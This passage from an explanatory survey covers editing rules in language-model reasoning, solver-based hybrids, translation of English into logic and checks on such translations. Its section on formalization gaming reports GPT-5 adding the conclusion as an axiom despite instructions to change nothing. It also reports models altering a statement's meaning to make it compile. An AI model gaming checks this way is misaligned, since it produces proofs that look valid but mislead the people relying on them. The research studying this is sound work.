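For Haiku, correcting the steps repaired 18 answers and spoiled none, a much better result than the older models achieved. But the wrong amounts had influenced Haiku's answers without determining them. In 19 cases, treating the original amounts as upper limits would change the result. Haiku got 16 of these wrong, but only five of its answers matched the figure those limits implied. An editor who deliberately changed the amounts would therefore have changed the answer, but usually not to the figure the new amounts implied.

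Luna and Gemma mostly reached the right answer despite the faulty steps, so they were more accurate than Haiku here but less controllable, at least through intermediate steps. All three models did best when given no steps.

### Letting a program take the last step

The most effective remedy in *Breaking the Chain* was to have the model pass the record to a program, which then computed the result. A model working on code, for example, had to hand over the trace and could no longer substitute its own calculation. Across the eight models tested this way, the gap between the two scores fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were small models on the grading task. Gemma-2 2B kept a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B one of 18, apparently because they had trouble copying the rubric into the required form.

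Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original problem was that models had difficulty applying the function. For code, they instead favour the explanation that capable models had been bypassing the trace. The remedy works for both problems, so its success can't show how much each contributed.

The program improved control but lowered accuracy, because it follows the record even when the model has written it badly. Average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on table claims, from 40 to 30 on code and from 59 to 50 on fact-checking, and stayed about the same on grading. Malformed calls to the program may explain some of the loss. In fact-checking, writing the record had already lowered accuracy, since models that gave a verdict without one were right 82 percent of the time.

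Models can also be trained to follow edits. Somov and colleagues showed models pairs of replies, one that followed an edit and one that ignored it, and trained them to prefer the first. For Qwen3-8B, the combined score for agreement before and after an edit rose from 52 to 73 percent on grading and from 30 to 37 percent on code. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent but the combined score stayed near 30 percent, so the model became much better at the task without becoming easier to correct.

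### Rules in the prompt or rules in a solver

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, go further and withhold the rules from the model that reads the questions. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, translates the written policy once into answer set programming, a logic language that can handle defaults. For each question, a second model fills in a form with the relevant facts, and a solver works out the answer. An editor who changes a rule in the program can be sure that the old version is gone. The remaining risk is that the second model records a fact wrongly, such as entering Rosa as full-time.

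Three of the four tests come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which contains 816 problems based on 95 real rules on airline baggage, basketball trades and US income tax. Language models at the time did badly on these problems with the rules in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 54 percent of the easiest airline problems and 21 percent of the hardest, while GPT-4o solved 2 percent of the easiest and none of the hardest.

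The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, in percent. For the last two columns, Nair and colleagues reworded each question in six ways without changing its meaning, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. These columns test the other half of controllability, that nothing should change without a reason.

| Policy | Rules in prompt | Rules in solver | Prompt, reworded | Solver, reworded |
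|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38 | 100 | 27 | 98 |
| Income tax | 7 | 31 | 0 | 29 |
| Basketball trades | 25 | 48 | 22 | 46 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 94 | 93 |

Adding the solver did not improve results on workplace conduct, where the policy consists of simple rules such as not working under the influence of drugs. The only difficulty is judging what a message means, which the language model does with or without the solver. One message was a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules. A small model misread it as an admission of vaping, a mistake the solver had no way to correct.

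The tax result has a different cause. All four models that Nair and colleagues tested scored 31 percent overall with the solver, and all four scored 58, 28 and 7 percent at the three levels of difficulty. Since the models used the same translated rules, the fault is almost certainly in those rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. All four models will give the same wrong answers until the program is repaired, but one person could repair it for all of them at once.

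The airline comparison somewhat favors the solver. The models' replies averaged only 63 tokens, which leaves little room for working out the charges on several bags. The policy also doesn't specify which bags count toward a passenger's free allowance. Nair and colleagues instructed the solver to pick the cheapest arrangement, but the benchmark's prompts don't include that instruction.

They also cite 40 percent as the best airline score in an earlier study where models wrote the program themselves. That figure comes from *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) and applies to programs written without worked examples. With examples, o3 solved 90.8 percent of a set of hard airline cases by writing programs in the logic language Prolog, compared with 37.8 percent when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 85.8 percent with programs and 6.2 percent directly. On hard tax calculations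 the order reversed, and Sonnet scored 21.6 percent with programs and 41.2 percent without. The models translated the rules afresh for every case, so a correction to one program would not carry over to the next.

Newer models now outperform the solver version on tax. With the rules in the prompt and reasoning switched on, Xiao and Cai found that GPT6 Luna solved 80 percent of the same 300 problems, Haiku 5.5 solved 70 percent and Gemma 4 31B solved 65 percent. None of these is its developer's strongest model. Some of their answers were marked wrong only because the benchmark's reference answers were wrong, and correcting those raised the scores to 87, 75 and 73 percent. The same correction could raise the solver version's score from 31 percent to at most 40 percent.

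For someone who only wants correct tax bills, a current reasoning model with the rules in its prompt now looks like a better choice than an incomplete translation. It is less clear whether the model is easy to control, because nobody in these experiments changed a tax rule and checked that the right bills changed. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test with up to 200 rules, stronger models reached better final answers, but their reasoning still matched poorly with the chain of rules that leads to the answer. A model that reaches the right answer in some other way may not respond properly when an editor changes a rule in the middle of that chain.

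### When a rule contradicts what the network has learned

The library's new rule uses "student" more narrowly than the ordinary sense the network learned in training. Both the written rule and the learned sense influence the network's next word, and nothing in the network's design gives the rule priority.

One consequence resembles what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "No part-timer is a student; Rosa is a part-timer; so Rosa is not a student" is valid, but people who know Rosa from her evening classes may hesitate to accept it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) classified arguments by validity and by the plausibility of their conclusions, and found that most models did better when the two agreed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*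 (2025) looks for the source of such effects in the models' internal representations.

The models in the first of these studies judged validity better than plausibility, whereas humans do the reverse. So despite the bias, the models can follow an odd rule, though less reliably than a natural one.

Other researchers study what a model does when a text directly contradicts what it has memorised. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which deals with computer code, uses a typical procedure. The researchers ask the model a question on its own, then ask it again with a text that contradicts its first answer. They sort the new answers by whether they follow memory, the text or neither.

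Results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study in which models kept their memorised answer 47 percent of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the text 96 percent of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The earlier study only swapped names in existing passages, whereas the later one used fluent passages written to support the new answer. If that explanation is right, an editor who replaces "enrolled" with "enrolled full-time" is making the weaker kind of change. Adding a sentence saying that part-timers no longer count as students might help.

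In *Task Matters* (2025), every model did worse when the right answer contradicted its built-in knowledge, except on tasks that required no such knowledge. This is mildly encouraging for the library, because no model has learned who pays the library's late fees. Built-in knowledge is mainly a risk where the rules use ordinary words like "student" or resemble common policies elsewhere.

Text can also override a model's built-in knowledge when it shouldn't. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge and disregard the passage it was given. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the passage was false but highly plausible. Whether the text overrides that knowledge depends on wording, plausibility and the type of question, so an editor may find that a rule that holds in one case fails in the next.

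Adjusting the network directly has not solved this. Early work identified some attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that favoured the text and others that favoured memory, which suggested that engineers could strengthen one group or weaken the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that a 2025 follow-up study found heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably.

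### What else an edit changes

TeachMe's results allow an estimate of the side effects of corrections in English. After the simulated feedback, answers to 74 of the 500 test questions went from wrong to right. But accuracy rose from 72.6 to 77.0 percent, a net gain of only 22 questions, so 52 other answers must have gone from right to wrong, or one in seven of those TeachMe had previously gotten right. In the experiment with people, 41 answers improved and 7 got worse.

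One of the seven concerned which animal uses gills to breathe water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, narrowly ahead of penguins. A user then taught it, for a different question, that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. The word search retrieved this irrelevant sentence for the gills question, which changed the scores just enough that TeachMe chose penguins instead. The sentence was true and clearly worded, and no one could have predicted the error from reading it.

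General instructions can have larger effects. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-235B that the record might have been altered and should take priority, its combined score on the grading task rose from 70 to 85 percent. On fact-checking, the same instructions cut its accuracy on unedited records from 40 to 4 percent. Guessing between two verdicts would give about 50 percent, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

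In logic, people can often work out the extent of a change before they make it, and a program can compare all the answers before and after. Xiao and Cai did this with the program that produces the reference answers for the tax problems. The tax form says that if credits exceed the tax, the difference counts as zero, and the program had left this out:

```
Old:   (tax − credits)        + other taxes − payments
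New:   max(0, tax − credits)  + other taxes − payments
```

The correction changed 27 of the 300 answers. The formulas show how much each of those changed and why the other 273 stayed the same. In one case, tax of $7,102 less credits of $8,192 had counted as −$1,090. Counting it as zero turned a $387 refund into a $703 bill.

An editor can rerun 300 questions with a language model too. But models may give different answers on identical runs, as Mazza and Levi found, so the editor would need several runs before and after the edit to separate its effect from chance.

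Editing a formal program has exact consequences, but fixing one mistake can still make a correct answer wrong. Xiao and Cai describe a Prolog program for a taxpayer, Alice, who supports her father Bob. Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, so it reached the correct total of $4,000. Removing the duplicate would have fixed a real mistake but lowered Alice's exemption to $2,000. Comparing the answers before and after the edit would flag her case, but a person would still have to work out that the old total was right.

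## Ambiguity in English and errors in translation to logic

An edit can only have the effect its author wants if the new sentence means what the author had in mind. Suppose the library ends its exemption for students and puts up this notice:

> All fees are not waived for students.

Some readers will think that students pay every fee. Others will think that students pay some fees but perhaps not all. It depends on whether "not" applies to each fee separately or to the whole claim that all fees are waived. With Waived(f) for "fee f is waived for students", the two readings are:

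```
Every fee is charged:      ∀f (Fee(f) → ¬Waived(f))
At least one is charged:   ¬∀f (Fee(f) → Waived(f))
```

Rosa, a student, has returned a book late. If the notice means that every fee is charged, a solver can prove that she has to pay the late fee. If it means only that at least one fee is charged, that could be the fee for replacing a lost card, so the answer is "unknown".

To translate a vague word into logic, a translator has to choose a cut-off that the original sentence doesn't contain. For example, if students who return a book "very late" lose the right to borrow, the formula needs a condition such as DaysLate(x) > 30. Any number will put two students who return their books a day apart on opposite sides of the cut-off, even though the library might have treated them alike.

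General statements with exceptions can look like universal rules. "Library books are due back after three weeks" counts as true in ordinary English even if short-loan books are due the next morning. A translation with ∀ contradicts the record of every short-loan book. Default logic can express the sentence, but the translator first has to recognise it as a default, without a word like "normally" to mark it as one.

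Some premises go unstated. Any reader of "Rosa's book was due on Friday and she brought it back on Monday" will infer that the book was late. A solver can't derive this until somebody adds the premises that the Monday came after that Friday and that a book returned after its due date is late.

Even a clear sentence can have several good translations. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three for "Every student passed some exam". One relates students to exams, one uses a single property called PassedSomeExam, and one says that each student has a sufficient grade in an exam. All three are acceptable, but the single property can't record which exam a student passed, and only the last version can record grades. The best choice depends on what else the rule base has to express. (The sentence is ambiguous as well,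 since it could mean that there is one exam that every student passed. None of the three formulas says that.)

### When it helps to leave a sentence alone

Defenders of English can argue that a system often does not need to resolve these ambiguities. If someone asks whether all fees are waived for students, the answer is "no" on both readings of the notice. A system that reasons in English statements can answer from the notice as written, while one that translates into logic must first pick a reading, even though the choice does not affect the answer.

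Keeping the original wording also lets a reader reinterpret it when new information arrives. If the library adds "Students still pay no late fees", a reader will realise that the notice meant "not all fees". A solver given the formula for "every fee" will instead have a contradiction, and someone will have to go back to the notice to find out why.

Vagueness can also be deliberate. A library may write "very late" so that its staff can make allowances for a student who was ill, and a limit of 30 days would remove that discretion.

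The drawback is that the network still has to interpret the notice whenever the answer depends on it, and its record doesn't show which reading it used. A formula at least fixes one reading for everybody, while the network might apply the notice to every fee when the question is about Rosa and only to some fees when it is about Omar.

Logic can also leave an ambiguity unresolved. A solver can work through the formulas for both readings and answer only where they agree, much as Amazon's checker returns a result only when its three translations match. But this covers only the readings that someone has written as formulas.

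### Valid proofs from the wrong axioms

In a hybrid system the language model chooses the reading, usually without mentioning that there was a choice. Suppose the library meant that students pay some fees, and the model writes the formula for "every fee". The solver then proves that Rosa owes the late fee:

```
1.  ∀f (Fee(f) → ¬Waived(f))     axiom, from the notice
2.  Fee(late)                    axiom
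3.  ¬Waived(late)                from 1 and 2
```

Line 3 follows from the lines above it, so any proof checker will accept it. The mistake is in line 1, an axiom, which a checker takes as given.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts such mistakes into mistranslations, additions, omissions and contradictions. The table gives examples of some of these, using the library's original rules, under which Rosa pays no late fees. The sentence to translate is "Anyone enrolled at the college is a student".

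| Error | What the model writes | Does Rosa pay late fees? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Enrolled(x) ∧ Student(x)) | No |
| Reversed direction | ∀x (Student(x) → Enrolled(x)) | Unknown |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Enrolled(x) → Student(x)) | Unknown |
| Dropped condition | ∀x Student(x) | No |
| Conclusion added as an axiom | the right formula, plus ¬PaysLateFees(rosa) | No |
| Contradiction | the right formula, plus ¬Enrolled(rosa) | Yes and no |

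Three of the six errors leave the answer for Rosa correct. Two of those three would also exempt all the library's other members. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of an accurate translation. For the same reason, Brunello and colleagues criticize the common practice of grading translations by the answers they lead to.

Writing formulas that a solver can read has become the easier part. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, have a language model break a sentence down clause by clause, and a program then assembles the formula. This gave well-formed output 99 percent of the time. But one of their own illustrations shows how little that guarantees. The sentence says that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. The formula printed for it is:

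```
(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))
```

This formula is well formed, but it is the exact negation of the sentence unless Aware stands for "is unaware", which nothing in the formula rules out. Brunello and colleagues point out that a symbol's name only hints at its meaning, and they recommend that a translation include an English description of every symbol.

### What GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did

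Kim and colleagues asked whether language models take advantage of this gap. A model that can't prove a conclusion from accurate axioms might write inaccurate ones that make the proof work. The researchers call this formalization gaming and define it by its effect, so the term implies nothing about the model's intentions.

They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar test called Multi-LogiEval. The models wrote their answers in Lean, a language for formal proofs whose checker accepts a file, or compiles it, only if every statement is well formed and every proof is valid. In the single-pass version, a model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof together, under one of three conditions:

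1. The model was free to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".
2. It had to prove the conclusion and, in a separate run, the negation of the conclusion. It could report failure in either run.
3. The task was the same as in the second condition, but the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

If a model proves both a conclusion and its negation, at least one translation must be wrong, unless the English premises contradict each other.

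Between 87 and 99 percent of the single-pass outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models couldn't prove an assigned statement, they mostly reported the failure. When they were free to choose, their "true" or "false" answers were correct 94 to 98 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 then examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs and judged the translation accurate in 95 of them. A valid proof from an accurate translation can't lead to a wrong answer, so in those cases the benchmark's own answer may be open to dispute, the model may have reported something other than what it proved, or Claude may have missed an error. One Multi-LogiEval question reads "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", and its premises imply that the weather was sunny and that Alex did not get burnt. The statement is true if it means "if Alex got sunburnt,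 the weather was sunny", but false if it means "Alex got sunburnt and the weather was sunny", which is the reading behind the benchmark's answer.

Claude missed some errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and Claude accepted it. So the finding of no systematic gaming covers only the errors that Kim and colleagues could detect. Pressure may also have had some effect. Claude judged the translation inaccurate in 35 percent of the wrong answers given after the hint, compared with 16 percent of the others, though these shares come from only 17 and 12 cases.

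### Two stages, two kinds of error

Kim and colleagues also tested an obvious precaution, having the model write the axioms before the proof. In the first stage the model wrote the axioms and the conclusion, and in the second it received them with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 added axioms anyway, in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues had Claude classify 105 of these cases. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge that the premises had left out, in 13 it had no basis, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms. GPT-5 added axioms more often after failed attempts at a proof.

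DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were mistranslated premises in the first stage. A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the two stages, but it can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations that way, because the axioms are the same in both.

One problem shows both kinds of error. The premises say that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo and that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question is whether the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the medal premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event, as the English does. To get from one to the other, it needed a rule that the premises don't state:

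```
HeldIn(event, place) ∧ WonAt(country, place) → WonAt(country, event)
```

GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of this rule, then answered "uncertain" despite having a valid proof. DeepSeek-R1 translated the medal premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial", and it gave the benchmark's answer, "true".

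A test that checks only answers would therefore mark the less accurate translation as right and the more accurate one as wrong. Most people would also adopt DeepSeek-R1's reading without thinking, but it leaves no trace of the assumption. This matters because the missing rule isn't true in general. Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Olympics, where the Soviet Union won the most medals, but the rule would imply that the United States did.

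Separating the stages also made the results less stable. Across three runs of each FOLIO problem, GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on 94 percent of problems in a single pass but on only 72 percent in two stages. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 92 and 68 percent. One reason was that the models translated the same sentence differently from run to run. For example, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

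### From compiling to meaning

Mathematics should be easier to translate than a library's rules, because mathematicians try to write precisely. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models could translate 227 theorem statements from university textbooks into Lean, without having to prove them. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its meaning at least 9 out of 10.

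| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with the compiler's error messages | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(For the last two rows GPT-5.2 was the only judge. For the older systems, leaving out Gemini changed the result on at most three statements each.)

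The third row gives the main result: 87.2 percent of the agent's translations compiled, but only 57.7 percent also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed this test, and they confirmed 54 as errors and judged the other 13 accurate. An expert checked a sample of the translations that passed and found about 4 percent wrong. After correcting for the test's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, roughly 61 percent of the statements had an accurate translation.

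Averaged over the other tools, error messages from the compiler raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the test of meaning. The messages show what Lean can't process, and the model may fix that by changing the statement's meaning.

Some errors come from conventions that the English leaves out. One textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It assumes, without saying so, that the matrices are invertible. The agent's translation looks the same, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions, and the translated theorem is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

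The newer models, which Zhang and colleagues ran in October 2026, appear to make far fewer errors. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but a review by two other models classified only 4 of those as real translation errors. The rest were mostly mistakes by the judge or faults in the textbook statements. The review isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 assessed its own translations in the first stage. It also covered only rejected translations, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown.

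Better translators also make a judge's warnings less useful. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then:

> share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If 30 percent of translations are wrong, a judge that accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones will be right in 79 percent of its rejections. If 1 percent are wrong, the same judge will be right in only 8 percent of its rejections.

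### Translating back

A translation into logic can be checked by translating it back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, go one step further so that a solver can do the comparison:

```
English rule → formula A → English again → formula B
               solver: are A and B equivalent?
```

Each translation is a separate call to a language model, so the model that writes formula B never receives the original rule. All the formulas use a vocabulary that people wrote in advance, which avoids mismatches between synonyms.

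Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules. When they differed, the researchers had a language model pick which of the three translations had gone wrong and redo it, up to three times. This raised the figures to 79 to 86 percent. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, the figures reached 91 percent for the traffic rules and 95 percent for the wildlife rules.

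Exceptions caused some of the remaining failures. When a rule suspended a duty under some condition, the English retranslation tended to restate the exception as a positive rule, so formula B had the opposite meaning.

To test whether agreement indicates an accurate formula, one of the three researchers judged 25 of the initial formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were accurate and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were accurate and 3 had a detail wrong. In this small sample, a pass is good evidence that the formula is accurate, but a failure is often a false alarm because the error can arise when translating back.

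The method can't catch an omission that both formulas share. If formula A omits "full-time" from "Anyone enrolled full-time is a student", the English retranslation will be "Anyone enrolled is a student", and formula B will match formula A. Ambiguity disappears in the same way. If formula A means that every fee is charged, the retranslation will be "No fee is waived for students". That sentence is clear, so it will produce the same formula again even if the library meant something else.

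### Comparing consequences

Two statements that mean the same thing have the same consequences, and the same statements imply them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses this to test whether a Lean formula means the same as the English mathematical statement it translates. A language model reads the English statement and lists statements that should follow from it or imply it. The system translates these into Lean too and tries to prove that they follow from the formula or imply it, as expected.

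A test of a translation has to check both what follows from the original sentence and what is enough to establish it. Suppose we translate the library's notice as "no fee is waived and the library closes on Sundays." Everything that follows from the notice also follows from this formula, so it would pass if we tested only consequences. It would fail the second check, because "no fee is waived" should be enough to establish the formula but isn't.

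Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on a benchmark they built of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements. It caught 89.6 percent of the inaccurate translations and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the accurate ones. Language models acting as judges caught 63.3 percent of the inaccurate ones. The method's test statements target four classes of error, such as a dropped hypothesis, and the benchmark covers the same four, so other errors may be harder to catch.

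The list of expected consequences also depends on how the language model reads the English. If the model takes the library's notice to mean "every fee", it will list "the late fee is not waived" as a consequence and reject the formula the library intended. Mohammad and Sheikh also acknowledge that some differences of convention don't affect what Lean can prove, so their test can't detect them.

### Two translations of the same step

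When a solver rejects a step in a chain of thought, either the reasoning or its translation into logic could be wrong. VeriCoT has this problem with every sentence it checks. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) tries to tell which is wrong by translating each step twice, once as written and once after a language model has restated it more strictly, with its hidden assumptions spelled out. If the two translations differ a lot, or if the failure goes away after a small change that the text allows, the system attributes the failure to the translation.

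Disagreement between the two translations is a useful warning, but it can also mean that the sentence is ambiguous and both are reasonable. Agreement proves less, since the two translations, like Amazon's three, can share a misreading. Cui and colleagues also accept a chain of thought if all its steps pass in at least one approved translation, so one lenient translation can let bad reasoning through.

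### Asking the author

The remaining remedy is to find out what the author meant. A precise question helps, and *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a way to produce one. A language model writes several candidate formulas for a sentence, and a solver arranges them by strength, so that each formula entails the ones below it. The language model then moves through the arrangement and judges at each step how far the sentence and its context support a stronger or weaker version. This yields the weakest candidates that imply the sentence and the strongest candidates that the sentence implies, and leaves whatever lies between them undecided.

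Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Four candidates give four meanings of "authenticated":

```
certificates on both sides          certificates on both sides
+ signed token                      + approved network address
              \                       /
               certificates on both sides
                          |
                valid credentials of any kind
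```

If the context is a service that handles card payments on an open network, under an industry standard that requires proof of authorisation for each payment, only the version with the signed token is left. If the only context is a requirement for two independent layers of protection, both versions at the top are good enough, but the rule doesn't require either in particular. The author is then asked whether the second layer has to be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do.

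The same method works on the library's notice. If there is at least one fee, "every fee is charged" entails "at least one fee is charged". The two formulas differ in truth value only if some fees are waived and others are not. So the clerk should ask the director whether students get any fee waived.

Acar and Goldweber tested how safely the method chooses a formula for rules about Amazon's cloud services. They counted a choice as unsafe if the formula would allow something the rule's author meant to forbid. Experts found that the method made no unsafe choices in 20 cases, while choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 5 of them. In a larger set of 152 rules, reviewers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they checked only suspicious cases, so there may be more.

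The method can only ask about readings that the language model generates. The author may also be unavailable or may never have considered the case. For example, the director may have copied the notice from another library and have no view about late fees until somebody asks.

### Why no solver can certify the match

A solver compares formulas with other formulas. It can show that two formulas are equivalent, that one is stronger, or that a set of them is contradictory. To show that a formula matches what the library meant, somebody would have to write that meaning as a formula too, and that translation would also need checking. Acar and Goldweber, whose other results are machine-checked theorems, say that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence", so they have to assume that it does.

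Adding axioms doesn't determine what the formulas mean, because the solver still uses only their form. The library can add an axiom that people are enrolled if they have registered for the current term, but then the meaning of the formula depends on what Registered and CurrentTerm stand for.

Systems that reason in English statements can also use the library's words in a way the library didn't mean. They have no formula to compare with the notice, so the only way to find out how such a system interprets it is to ask about particular cases, such as Rosa's late fee and Omar's lost card, and check the answers with the director.

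## How much certainty is lost without formal proof?

Suppose the director has read every formula in the library's rule base and confirmed what it means. If a solver then proves that Rosa pays no late fees, the proof guarantees only that this follows from those formulas. The formulas could still be false if the college roll is out of date, or incomplete if nobody entered the exception for students who have lost a book. Without the director's check, the accuracy of the translation into logic would also be in doubt.

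The guarantee still has a definite value. The conclusion of a valid derivation can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

> P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + P(premise 2 is false) + …

Rosa's exemption depends on four premises. If each has a 99 percent chance of being true, the exemption has at least a 96 percent chance of being right, no matter how many steps the derivation takes.

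When a neural network makes the inferences, each step can introduce an error. Yang and colleagues, who built NLProofS, give an example in which an earlier system's conclusion mentioned June without any support from the premises. A second network can check the steps, as the verifier in NLProofS does, but it makes mistakes too, and researchers can only estimate how often by testing it on a sample. If a checker makes no mistakes on 300 sampled steps, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The estimate also applies only to steps like those in the sample.

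### Ten steps at 95 percent

If each step a model writes has a 95 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that all ten steps of a chain are valid is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The 95 percent figure is realistic, since a theorem prover confirmed 93 percent of the models' steps in Canoğlu and Qara's tests.

Now add a checker that accepts 95 percent of valid steps and 20 percent of invalid ones, and keep only the chains in which it accepts every step:

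```
Valid and accepted:              0.95 × 0.95       = 0.9025
Invalid and accepted:            0.05 × 0.20       = 0.0100
Chance an accepted step is valid:  0.9025 ÷ 0.9125  ≈ 0.989
Chance ten accepted steps are:     0.989¹⁰          ≈ 0.90
```

Out of 100 chains, the checker passes about 40, and 36 of those are valid throughout. It rejects the other 60, including 24 that had nothing wrong with them. Longer chains fare much worse:

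| Steps | Valid throughout, no checker | Passed by the checker | Valid throughout, among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 1% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 33% |

To make the ten-step chains that pass 99 percent reliable, the checker would have to accept fewer than 2 percent of invalid steps.

In September 2026 Anthropic's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in some 13 million lines of code, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of being invalid, the chance that all of them were valid would be about two in a million. So a proof that long is only worth having if the checker applies exact rules.

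### When errors are not independent

Errors tend to cluster in hard questions, which raises the share of flawless chains for a given average step validity. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with steps that are valid 99 percent of the time, and half are hard, with steps that are valid 91 percent of the time. The average is still 95 percent, but about 65 percent of ten-step chains are valid throughout, compared with 60 percent if every step were equally reliable. This doesn't help someone with a hard question, because only 39 percent of the hard chains are valid throughout. With the same average, the share of flawless chains can range from 50 percent, if no chain contains more than one error, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in the same few chains.

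Other kinds of dependence make the simple calculation too optimistic. If the 95 percent comes from tests of single steps, it may be too high for the ninth step of a long chain, where the model has more text to process and may be building on an earlier mistake. The checker may also tend to miss the same errors the model makes, especially if it is a copy of that model. If it accepts 60 percent of this model's invalid steps instead of 20 percent, the share of flawless chains among those that pass falls from 90 to 72 percent.

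An invalid step doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. Quanta Magazine reports that all of them were minor and correctable. The calculation measures how often the reasoning is flawless, so the conclusions may be right more often than that.

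### Rule puzzles that broke early networks

Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker networks were right about 99 percent of the time on puzzles like those in their training data. Work published in 2022 showed that this score was a poor guide to their accuracy on other puzzles.

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) tested whether networks could tell if a set of English rules can all be true together, a property called satisfiability. Entailment reduces to the same problem, which is why a resolution proof starts by denying the conclusion. RuleTaker's puzzles were very easy as satisfiability problems. On at least half of them, the solver Z3 never had to try a truth value and follow its consequences.

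Richardson and Sabharwal made harder puzzles by generating random formulas and turning them into English. The formulas in a random set can almost always be true together when there are few conditions for each variable, and almost never when there are many. The hardest cases lie in between, where about half the sets can be true together and surface features reveal little about which ones. Two networks that had scored 97.5 and 98.7 percent on ordinary RuleTaker puzzles scored 57.7 and 59.6 percent on hard ones, where guessing would give 50. These puzzles had only five to seven variables, so there were at most 128 combinations of truth values to try.

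Training on hard puzzles helped a great deal. A network trained on more than 100,000 puzzles about food, with rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", averaged 93.4 percent on new puzzles with 5 to 12 variables. Accuracy on larger hard puzzles fell to 81 percent at 20 variables, 73 at 30, 61 at 40 and 52 at 50. A solver uses the same procedure at every size, so the only effect of a larger puzzle may be a longer running time.

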